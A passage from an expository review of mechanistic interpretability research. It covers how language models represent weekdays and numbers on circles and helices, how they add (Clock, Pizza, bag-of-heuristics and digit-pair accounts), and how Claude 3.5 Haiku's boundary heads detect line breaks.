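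*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 has circular representations of weekdays and months but achieves only trivial accuracy on questions such as "two days from Monday". This is another reason not to infer the operation from a circular representation.

Even when a model arranges the weekdays in a circle, the points between the days may have no meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations steadily round the circle in an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if it had seven separate states. The points between days didn't represent the time of day either. Naming an hour moved the activation by at most 6.3° round the circle, and moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.

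With only seven separate states, a model could find the next weekday either by rotation or by using a list. Gupta and colleagues found that neighbouring weekdays were between 44° and 60° apart, so a single turn of 51.4° would always land within 9° of the next day. But there are no meaningful values between the days, so nobody can check whether a mechanism carries Monday afternoon to Tuesday afternoon. Any test for weekdays has to rely on how the model stores and changes the seven values.

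### Choosing heads by where they attend

A band in the OV matrix gives the next item only if the head attends to the right token. After "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", a head that moves one step forward outputs "Thursday" if it attends to "Wednesday", but outputs "Wednesday" again if it attends to "Tuesday".

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, started from the attention pattern instead of the OV matrix. The study used three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. Each model had to continue 118 sequences of days, months, ordinals or numbers. Xu looked for heads that attend from the last item to itself, scored by how far this attention exceeds the attention to other positions. Xu then replaced the outputs of the top five heads in each model with their averages,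 and did the same with random sets of five heads from the same layers:

| Model | Accuracy before removal | Change without the top five heads (percentage points) | Change without random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38.1 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −80.5 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | −1.7 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

In Pythia 1B, the top head gives only 7 per cent of its attention to the last item and 91 per cent to the one before. It still passes because the score is a ratio, and 7 per cent is high compared with the roughly 2 per cent left for all the remaining positions. A head can therefore score high without having the pattern that Xu was looking for.

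The removals show other problems. All five of OLMo's heads are in the first layer, where the model does its basic processing of the input, and removing almost any five heads there does serious damage. OLMoE's top head gives 95 per cent of its attention to the last item, as a successor head should, yet removing it and the other four hardly affects accuracy. Removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowers accuracy by 57.6 points in OLMoE and 28 points in Pythia 1B. Removing Pythia's top five heads lowers accuracy by 38.1 points, but this is well within the range for random heads, and because Xu removed all five together, the drop doesn't show what the top head contributes.

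These results don't show that Pythia 1B lacks a successor head in the original sense, because Xu didn't compute the effective OV matrix. Gould and colleagues had found high successor scores in every Pythia model with at least a billion parameters that they tested on Roman numerals. Pythia 1B therefore probably has a head whose OV matrix maps an item to the next one, and Xu's ranking may have missed it. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how transformers count, uses the name more carefully, calling certain attention patterns "successor-like" without assuming that the heads increment anything.

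## Addition in language models

A successor head always moves one step, but in addition the size of the step depends on the second number. If b is fixed in a + b, addition translates a by b, so the connections from a to the sum form a diagonal shifted by b. A network that adds must therefore produce a different shifted diagonal for each b, which no single fixed matrix from a to the sum can do.

### Two slices of one table

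Last digits make a small example, since there are only ten of them and they wrap around after 9. This is the matrix for b = 6, with a 1 wherever the first number's last digit should lead to that last digit in the sum:

| Sum ends in | a = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · |
| 1 | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · |
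| 2 | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · |
| 3 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · |
| 4 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · |
| 5 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 7 | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 8 | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 9 | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · |

The band starts six rows below the main diagonal and wraps around after a = 3. If both numbers vary instead, and a 1 marks each pair whose sum ends in 5, the band runs the other way:

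| First number ends in | b = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · |
| 1 | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · |
| 2 | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 3 | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 4 | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 5 | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 6 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 |
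| 7 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · |
| 8 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · |
| 9 | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · |

Both grids are slices through the same cube, whose axes are the last digits of a, b and the sum. The first slice holds b fixed and the second holds the sum fixed.

If the digits lie on a circle, adding b means rotating a's point by an angle proportional to b. The formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, but a matrix can only add them, so the network needs a nonlinear step that combines the two numbers.

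### Digit-pair latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic looked for this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. They ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. For each latent active at the equals sign, they drew an operand plot, which shows the latent's activity with a on one axis and b on the other. A stripe parallel to an axis means the latent responds to one of the numbers, and a diagonal stripe means it responds to a range of sums. A regular grid of dots means it responds to a pair of last digits, such as 6 and 9.

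The model computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. In one, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a latent for that pair, which feeds latents for sums ending in 5. In another, latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to latents for a sum near 92. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so these two results determine the answer without a separate step for carrying. This works only if the rough estimate is within 5 of the true sum; an estimate of 89, for example, would give 85.

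The researchers also explain why the model needs latents for pairs. Suppose a latent's input, before its nonlinearity, is the sum of a contribution from a, a contribution from b and a constant. Then its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active on the first two, it must also be active on at least one of the others. So although a latent for one pair can read directly from latents for separate numbers, a latent for "the sum is 5" can't, because it would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

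To test the paths, they reversed the sign of whole groups of latents. Reversing the latents for the final 6 left the rough path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Reversing those for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected if both numbers ended in 6, so the errors don't follow a simple rule. Reversing the latents for the pair 6 and 9 spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers.

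The pair latent is also active outside explicit sums. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering effectively starts from 1959. Replacing the latent for 6 and 9 with one for two 9s changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the latent is a reusable part of addition rather than a memorized answer to 36 + 59.

These results come from individual prompts, but the virtual weights show similar connections across inputs. The researchers kept only latents active on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts, which removes much of the interference from unrelated latents. Most of the remaining connections made sense given the operand plots. Latents for single numbers feed latents for pairs, which feed latents for sums. The latents for 6 and 9 also directly promote answers ending in 5.

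### How separate entries produce a band

Suppose a network has one latent for each of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits. If b stays at 6 while a runs from 0 to 9, ten of these latents become active in turn, and their outputs fill the first grid exactly. The ten latents that promote a final 5 fill the second. Both patterns are perfectly regular, even though each entry comes from a separate latent. If the latents ignore the order of the two numbers, the network needs only 55 of them.

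The first band disappears if b can vary. A first number ending in 9 feeds ten pair latents, one for each possible b, which together promote each last digit of the sum once. Multiplying the weights from first digits to pairs by the weights from pairs to sums therefore gives the same value in every cell. The sorted virtual weights from a to the sum have no band, even though the network adds perfectly. Attribution edges measured on prompts with b = 6 would show the band again, but they would show it for any network that answers correctly, because they cover only active latents.

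### Numbers on a helix

The case for a geometric map starts from how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three open-weight models that answer between 77 and 98 per cent of two-digit additions correctly. They fitted the activations for each number a with

helix(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

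where C is a matrix that places these nine quantities in the model's activation space. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, the circle with period 2 separates odd from even, and the straight part grows with the number. They call the whole curve a generalised helix.

To find out whether the models use this curve, they gave each model a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with a fitted one for the right number. They then measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. These are the largest rises at any layer of GPT-J:

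| Replacement activation | Rise in the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|
| Actual activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight part | 6.83 |
| Nine main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The nine main directions capture as much of the variation as any nine directions can, so beating them is a strong result for the helix. The fit also depends on the order of the numbers, because when Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled them before fitting, the helix had no useful effect. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers also worked on the other 20 per cent. But for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the helix did worse than the main directions, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

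They call their account of addition the Clock, a name from earlier work on small transformers. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. In these tests, the nine-parameter helix for a + b matched the model's activations better at some layers than 27 main directions did. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough to answer 80 per cent of the prompts. Modelling those neurons' inputs with waves of the same four periods preserved roughly three-quarters of their performance.

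With b fixed, a rotation would turn each circle by 2πb/T. If the four circles have equal strength, an answer that is off by d scores

cos(πd) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/100).

The correct answer scores 4, an answer off by 10 scores 3.81, and an answer off by 1 scores 1.12, so errors of 10 should be common. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. But Haiku's method of combining a last digit with a rough size would also produce errors of 10, so this pattern doesn't favour a rotation over that method.

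Kantamneni and Tegmark also explain why a model might use circles rather than a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, with an R² of 0.997, and added positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Even small errors in position can move the result to a neighbouring number.

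"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" shows that the inputs and the result lie on helices, but it does not isolate the rotation that would take one to the other. A lookup table could also take two points on a helix and return a third. The helix also fit a + b less well in Llama3.1-8B, and the paper suggests that this model may use a modified algorithm because its MLPs have a different design.

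### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two sizes of Llama 3, but reached a different conclusion. They argue that these models add by combining many partial rules, which they call a bag of heuristics, with no single algorithm coordinating them.

In Llama3-8B, the calculation happens mainly in the MLPs of the second half of the network, where 200 neurons per layer are enough for most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern in the inputs and promote a fixed set of answers. For example, one neuron is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron and others with unrelated rules each slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer.

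Nikankin and colleagues classified each neuron by comparing the prompts that activated it most with the prompts that fitted a given rule. They assigned the neuron to that rule if the two sets overlapped by more than 60 per cent. This way, they found at least one rule for 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

When they then removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, with less effect on other prompts. The drop was only partial because many other rules support each answer. In a second experiment, they used a prompt's numbers to work out which rules should apply to it and removed neurons for several of those rules at once. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer for the applicable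 rules brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested, so the model does not seem to have used a separate mechanism earlier in training.

The removals are convincing evidence that the neurons matter for the prompts their rules describe, but much weaker evidence against a rotation. A neuron that responds to one direction of the period-10 circle is most active for sums with a particular last digit, so the procedure could label it "the sum ends in 5". Removing it would hurt performance on those sums most, as both accounts predict. To tell whether the neurons are a loose collection of rules or parts of one map, we also need to know how their outputs combine.

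### Same circles, different algorithms

Even when a small network's number embeddings form a clear circle, the circle does not establish which algorithm the network uses to add. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, so sums wrap around after 58. One network had ordinary attention. The other gave every input the same attention, so it could not use attention to multiply one number by another. Both learned embeddings that lay on circles.

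The network with ordinary attention uses the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier. It multiplies the coordinates of a and b, as the addition formula requires, and gets a point whose angle is the sum of theirs. With w as the angle between consecutive numbers, its score for an answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)).

The other network uses what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the average of the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and the average of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9. Both sums are 6 on the clock, and both averages lie on the line through 3 and 9. Every sum has a line of its own, and the lines divide the circle into slices. The network only has to find the right line, and it can treat the two ends alike by taking an absolute value, which is easy to do with ReLU. Its score for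 c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor comes from the length of the average, which shrinks as the two points move apart. Opposite points, such as 3 and 9 or 1 and 7, average to the centre of the circle, where all the lines meet, so the sum can't be recovered from the average.

With b = 3 on the 12-hour clock, the Clock and Pizza matrices both have their strongest entries in a band three places off the diagonal. In the Clock's matrix, these entries are all 1, so the matrix is shift-only. In the Pizza's, they are 1 at a = 3, 0.87 at a = 5, 0.5 at a = 7 and 0 at a = 9. A plot showing only the band's position would not distinguish the two algorithms.

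The trained networks matched these formulas well. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the Pizza network's embeddings, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The Pizza network gave the right answer 32.8 per cent of the time with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Clock network was always right with three circles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that extra circles also help a Clock network, by making the right answer stand out from nearby answers.

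*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract method. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the network outputs the number that these sets have in common. In one Pizza network, for example, the neurons in one group respond to about every fourth number. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Whether two networks count as using the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

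The helix is ambiguous in the same way, because finding circles for a, b and a + b in GPT-J does not show that the model multiplies coordinates as the Clock does. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that even one-layer transformers have many possible solutions and that the Clock may be only one of several methods a language model uses.

### Both accounts in one model

Researchers still often present the two accounts as rivals. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts most earlier work into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists geometric representations as an alternative to heuristic neurons. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes another account, in which the model tracks carrying as a continuous quantity and makes errors when noise affects how it rounds that quantity to a digit.

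Feucht and colleagues come closer to testing both accounts on one model, although they did not set out to compare them. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of one MLP, for both ordinary addition and questions about dates and times. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. When the researchers instead removed all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy fell only to 86 per cent.

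These neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group responds periodically to the sum and writes to a plane that represents the sum's sine and cosine at that period. Within a group, each neuron adds a vector in a fixed direction, with a length and sign that depend on the neuron's activity. Together, these vectors point to the sum's position on a circle in the plane. The classification into heuristics lacks this evidence about the neurons' outputs.

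One neuron in the period-5 group fits both accounts. Llama's MLPs calculate a neuron's activity by multiplying two factors. For questions about hours, one of this neuron's factors is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is active when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Taken alone, the neuron looks like an entry in a lookup table, much like Haiku's latent for 6 and 9, but its output is also one of the arrows that together give the sum's position on a circle.

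Multiplying two factors could also supply the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. If one factor follows cos α and the other cos β, their product is

½ cos(α + β) + ½ cos(α − β).

A second neuron that multiplies sin α by sin β can cancel the unwanted part, since cos α cos β − sin α sin β = cos(α + β). This is idealised, because one of the real factors also passes through a nonlinearity. In questions about dates and times, each factor responds to a different number in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In ordinary addition, both factors of every neuron respond to both numbers, so the evidence for this calculation is weaker there.

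A table with one neuron per pair of last digits would need at least 55 neurons, so these 28 can't be such a table. The same neurons also contribute to different answers. Removing only the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from correct months to neighbouring months, as expected if this removed information about whether the sum was odd or even.

Feucht and colleagues then changed the sine and cosine values to those of a different sum, using directions they had found with ordinary addition problems. The model's answers about months, weekdays and hours changed to match. But the researchers had to make the new values ten times as large as the originals, so other information in the activations probably also affects the answer.

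Haiku's digit-pair latents might also belong to a geometric calculation. If the last digits of a and b each lie on a circle, their combinations lie on a two-dimensional surface, and a sparse dictionary could tile that surface as it tiles a single circle. One latent would then respond near the point for 6 and 9 whether or not the model stores that pair separately. The Anthropic researchers say that their latents may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation. However, some important latents, such as those for sums that begin with 9, don't fit a description in terms of waves, so circles alone are unlikely to explain all of Haiku's addition.

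## Line-break detection in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku also does arithmetic on numbers that never appear in its input. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings, each line ends before the first word that would not fit. To predict these breaks, the model has to work out how much room is left on the line and whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues traced this calculation to a few attention heads they call boundary heads. The QK matrices of these heads produce a shifted diagonal, and here there is also good evidence about where the shift comes from.

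### Two lengths at two positions

The paper's main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. The last line ends with "called" at 42 characters, and the natural next word is "aluminum". Eight characters are left, but "aluminum" needs ten with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the line should break. Haiku assigns a line break a probability of 0.79.

The model has to compare the character count with the line width. The character count is the number of characters since the last line break, up to and including the current token. The line width is the number of characters between one line break and the next, and the model represents it at the newline tokens. An attention head therefore has to bring together the count at the current token and the width at an earlier newline. The input contains neither number. Tokens carry no character counts, and a finished line only limits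 what the document's width could be, since its last word fitted and the following word did not.

To measure how Haiku represents these lengths, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### Ten latents on a curve

They then computed the mean activation at each character count for every latent in a crosscoder with 10 million latents. Ten latents had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Two of them were active on the word "called", one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. The ranges become much wider as the count grows. A second family of latents, active on newline tokens, covers the possible line widths in a similar way.

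For most counts, two of the ten latents are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. This suggested that the latents were tiling a curve. The researchers then averaged the layer 2 activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95 per cent of the variance of these averages. In the first three directions, the curve resembles a helix. Rebuilding the activations from the ten latents alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each latent's output direction.

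A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this analysis alone would have missed the curve. A linear regression can also predict position along the long axis of a helix, so the high R² doesn't establish that the model stores the count along a line. The difference matters because inner products between positions on a line don't produce a band.

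For the connection matrices, the researchers trained one probe for each character count from 1 to 150, and another 150 for the line widths. The count probes had a typical error of 5 characters, which is large when the line-break decision depends on whether eight or ten characters are left. Six directions captured 82 per cent of the variance among the count probes' weight vectors, less than they captured for the average activations, so the probes only partly follow the curve.

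### How the latents led to the heads

Before finding the curve, Gurnee and colleagues tried to explain the behaviour by training probes and copying activations between prompts, but made little progress. They were probing for a mixture of token position and line width, which the model doesn't represent cleanly. They also didn't expect to find the line width only at newline tokens.

An attribution graph for the aluminum prompt gave them a better starting point. It had several edges from the previous newline to latents that predict a line break, so some attention head was carrying information from that newline to the current word. To find out why the head attended there, they used the method of Kamath and colleagues to split its attention score into contributions from pairs of latents. The most important latent at the newline responded to previous lines of 40 to 60 characters, and the most important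 one at the current word responded to counts of 35 to 50 characters.

This pair helps show which quantities the head compares, but it is almost no evidence of an offset. The midpoints of the two ranges, 50 and 42.5, are very close to the width and count in the prompt. Any latents active on this prompt would have to respond most strongly to values near those, whatever the head does at other lengths. To see whether the head applies the same offset at other lengths, the researchers needed a matrix that covered counts and widths not in the prompt.

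### The matrix and its controls

They multiplied the width probes by the head's key weights and the count probes by its query weights, which places both sets in the small space where the head compares positions. Then they computed the cosine similarity of every count with every width. They made the same comparison without the head, using the probes as they stand in the residual stream (the identity map), and with a random head from the same layer:

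| Comparison | Where similarity is highest | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Identity map | Count equals width | About 0.25 |
| Boundary head | Count is slightly below width | About 1 |
| Random head | Almost no structure | – |

With the identity map as a control, a count of 60 in the residual stream is most similar to a width of 60, though only weakly. This shows that the two sets of probes were not offset from the start, as they would have been if, for example, newlines stored every width a few characters too low. The head's weights therefore move the band off the diagonal and make the match much stronger.

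The random head tests whether even an arbitrary map might produce a band, since both curves are smooth and lie in a few dimensions. It produced none in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, but this is only one head, and it may read other parts of the activations. Three boundary heads in their appendix are a better control. One aligns counts with equal widths, one with larger widths, and one with smaller widths. All three read both curves, so the curves alone can't explain the offset.

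A head that aligns a character count with a smaller line width may help the model detect that the current line is already longer than an earlier one. This can happen because finished lines, the model's only evidence of the width limit, often stop short of it. If the previous line stopped at 44 characters in a document wrapped at 50, the current line can be at 47 and still have room. How Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the limit is still unknown.

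To measure an offset, the researchers found the highest entry in each row of the matrix, took its distance from the main diagonal, and averaged these distances. Suppose the row for a count of 60 peaks at a width of 66, and the row for 100 peaks at 108. The offsets are 6 and 8 characters, and the average is 7. Offsets of 1 and 13 would also average 7, so the average alone doesn't show that the matrix is shift-only. In a shift-only matrix, the line through the peaks must also stay parallel to the diagonal. Gurnee and colleagues draw this line on their plots, so readers can see the regularity as well as the average.

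### What the match establishes

A similarity of about 1 along the band is much stronger evidence than the band alone. It means that the head's weights map the curve of counts almost exactly onto the curve of widths, shifted by a few characters. A geometric explanation requires this alignment, which the band alone does not establish.

The curves' low dimensionality is also hard to reconcile with a lookup table that stores a separate entry for each count. If each curve needs about six dimensions, the part of the QK matrix that connects them has only about 6 × 6 = 36 adjustable numbers. These have to align more than a hundred counts with the right widths, and changing the match for a count of 60 would also change it for 59, 61 and many others. The gap is smaller with ten latents on each side, since a table of ten separate entries needs ten dimensions and the curve has about six, but even then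 the entries can't be fully independent.

There are two reasons not to take the value of 1 too literally. First, cosine similarity ignores vector lengths, which affect attention scores. Second, stretching one direction in a head's query weights and shrinking it by the same factor in the key weights changes the cosines but leaves every attention score the same. The exact similarity therefore depends partly on how training happened to split the scaling between the two sets of weights.

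Checking the heads' attention on real text avoids both problems. Gurnee and colleagues plotted how much attention each boundary head paid to the newline at each number of characters remaining. As the matrices predicted, each head's attention peaked at a different distance from the end of the line. The matrices were computed only from weights and probes, so the two results could easily have disagreed. Plotting attention against the characters remaining doesn't show whether a head behaves the same way in narrow and wide documents.

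The boundary heads combine translation with comparison. The QK matrix shifts the character count forward by a few characters to compare it with the line width. The head uses the shifted count only for this comparison, and outputs a signal that the end of the line is near. Treating the count as the curve that moves is a convention, because shifting the widths back by the same distance would give the same attention scores.

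### Why one offset is not enough

A single boundary head's attention is highest at one distance from the end of the line and falls on either side, so two different distances can produce the same output. In Haiku, the head that the researchers number 0 can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Relying on this head alone would be a serious problem for the model, because most words fit into 17 characters and many don't fit into 5.

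A second head with a different offset resolves the ambiguity. Suppose one head responds most strongly at 11 characters remaining and another at 3, and that each response falls to zero over 12 characters:

| Characters remaining | Head that peaks at 11 | Head that peaks at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 17 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first head gives the same response at 5 and 17, but the second doesn't, so the pair of responses identifies the distance.

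Haiku's boundary heads usually come in sets of about three, and several layers have similar sets. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues studied most closely, the output of head 0 changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. Head 1's output changes most between 10 and 20, and head 2's between 5 and 15. Each head's output moves almost along a single line, presumably because the head copies much the same content from the newline in varying amounts. Adding the three outputs gives a two-dimensional curve, with the values of characters remaining spaced evenly along it.

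After finding one boundary head, the researchers reasoned that a single head could not produce a curved output and predicted that there would be others, which they then found. The successful prediction is good evidence for the geometric account, because a list of connections between latents gives no obvious reason to expect more heads.

Line-break detection also shows how a model can subtract without a separate shifted diagonal for every possible answer. The addition in the last section needed a different shift for each second number, but here three fixed offsets cover about 20 characters because the relative strengths of the heads indicate the distances in between.

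### From probes to latents

All these matrices connect probes, though the researchers found the heads through the latents. They state that virtual weights between latents, computed through the heads' matrices, would describe the same calculation, apart from reconstruction error. Such a matrix would very likely have some kind of band, because the ten latents reconstruct the curve well. But the paper doesn't show such a matrix, and it would look quite different from the matrix of probes because the latents' ranges widen.

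Suppose ten count latents and ten width latents respond most strongly to 5, 10, 17, 26, 37, 50, 66, 85, 108 and 135 characters, and a head matches every count with a width 8 characters larger. These values are invented, but their spacing grows roughly as Haiku's ranges do. A count of 10 should match a width of 18, which is just past the next latent. A count of 50 should match 58, halfway to the next latent, and a count of 108 should match 116, less than a third of the way. Measured in latents, the 8-character offset therefore shrinks from 1.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.3.

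For counts above 50, the strongest entry in each row would lie on the main diagonal. The shift would show only in the entries beside it, which would be larger on one side than on the other. A researcher who looked only at the strongest entry in each row would find a shift at the start of the range and none at the end, and might conclude that the head works only for narrow text.

Conversely, a straight band can mislead when the latents' preferred values are unevenly spaced. If each latent prefers a value 1.3 times the previous latent's, a band one latent off the diagonal means multiplication by 1.3. It would match a count of 20 with a width of 26, and a count of 100 with a width of 130. A head with this pattern would respond 6 characters before the end of a narrow line and 30 characters before the end of a wide one, which is of little use for deciding whether a word fits.

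Latents can still convey an offset smaller than the spacing between them. The attention score is a sum over all pairs of active latents, and each pair's contribution depends on how active both are. As the count rises from 100 to 105, activity moves gradually from one latent to the next, which changes the score. The shift therefore appears in the matrix only as a pattern across several entries.

The probes have evenly spaced preferred values, so a fixed offset in characters shifts the band by the same amount throughout their matrix. But the probes' responses widen at higher counts, which makes the band thicker there and the position of the highest entry in a row less certain.

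Widening should also make the slide less exact, because a rotation turns every point by the same angle for each character, while Haiku's curve covers less distance per character at high counts. Gurnee and colleagues tested how close the curve comes to a sum of sines and cosines, which a linear map can slide exactly. The sines and cosines explained at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the same number of best-fitting directions. So the curve is close to one that a rotation could slide exactly, and an offset of a few characters out of 150 doesn't require a perfect match.

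A later study of Haiku's heads gives another reason to test an apparent rule over its whole range. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that an early head that helps to compute the line width also does two unrelated things, connecting the pieces of long words and connecting the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The latents involved in single examples suggested that it connected the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the latents had revealed.

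Luger and colleagues also computed virtual weights between latents through this head and found that the latents most strongly connected to a year latent were all about years. The same method could produce the missing matrix of weights between count and width latents. Luger and colleagues consider each line-breaking head interpretable on its own. This makes such a matrix more promising than if the comparison were spread across heads that make sense only together.

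### Extra bands from ringing

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average response of each count probe at every count as a matrix, and found a strong diagonal with two faint bands on each side. For example, a probe for 60 characters responds most strongly near 60. Its response falls at counts above and below that, then partly recovers further away.

These extra bands are ringing, as in the example with 12 latents on a circle. They appear in the average activations, the probes' weight vectors and the latents' output directions. Over the first four layers, the ringing gets stronger as the main peak narrows and resolution improves.

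When a boundary head moves the main band off the diagonal, the extra bands from ringing appear in its matrix too. A reader could easily mistake them for additional offsets, especially since Haiku has several heads with different offsets. One way to tell them apart is to compare the counts with themselves, without any head. Ringing already appears in that comparison, at about the same distance from the main band, while an additional offset learned by the head would appear only after multiplication by the head's weights.

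The extra bands do little harm to the model because attention grows exponentially with the score. Suppose a newline competes with one other token that scores 6. The newline gets about 98 per cent of the attention if it scores 10 on the main band, but only about 2 per cent if it scores 2 on an extra band. A band clearly visible in a plot of similarities can therefore have almost no effect on where the head attends.

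### Dictionaries of different sizes

Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found that the latents covered very similar ranges in each, including the gradual widening, so the ten latents don't appear to be an accident of dictionary size. They call the tiling canonical in this sense. If Haiku's curve behaved like the circle that Michaud and colleagues studied, a larger dictionary would tile it more finely and give a larger matrix. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line, where the count can't go below zero, fixes the first latent's place and the others follow from it.

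Three related dictionaries trained on the same model divided the curve in the same places, which shows that the division is reproducible. The word "canonical" might also suggest that the model itself divides the count into ten separate ranges, but this agreement doesn't show that. Bhalla and colleagues later reported a different result for Llama3.1-8B, where many partly redundant latents covered the same parts of a curve. The two studies used different models, dictionaries and variables, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

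The researchers also found some splitting in Haiku. Three latents respond to counts of roughly 20 to 45 characters. One is active for every line width, another responds most strongly on wide lines, and the third responds most strongly when the count is close to the end of the line. Sorting latents only by the count that activates them most would put all three in nearly the same position, although their connections could differ a great deal. The third latent's activity also already reflects a comparison between the count and the width, so including it in a matrix that is supposed to explain the comparison would mix an input with something closer to the result.

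### What the interventions test

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the model's activations and its input to test parts of their account. These experiments are strong evidence about the representations, but they bear less directly on the shift:

| Intervention | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Set the main directions of the count curve to zero in one early layer | Predictions get much worse only where the next token is a newline | Whether the model uses the count subspace |
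| Replace the average activation for one count with that for another | The model changes whether it breaks the line | Whether position on the curve affects the decision |
| Do the same two things to the curve for characters remaining | Similar results | Whether the model uses the result of the comparison |
| Insert "@@" into the text | Heads that look back to the previous newline also attend to "@@", and the model is less likely to break the line | Whether these heads supply the line lengths |

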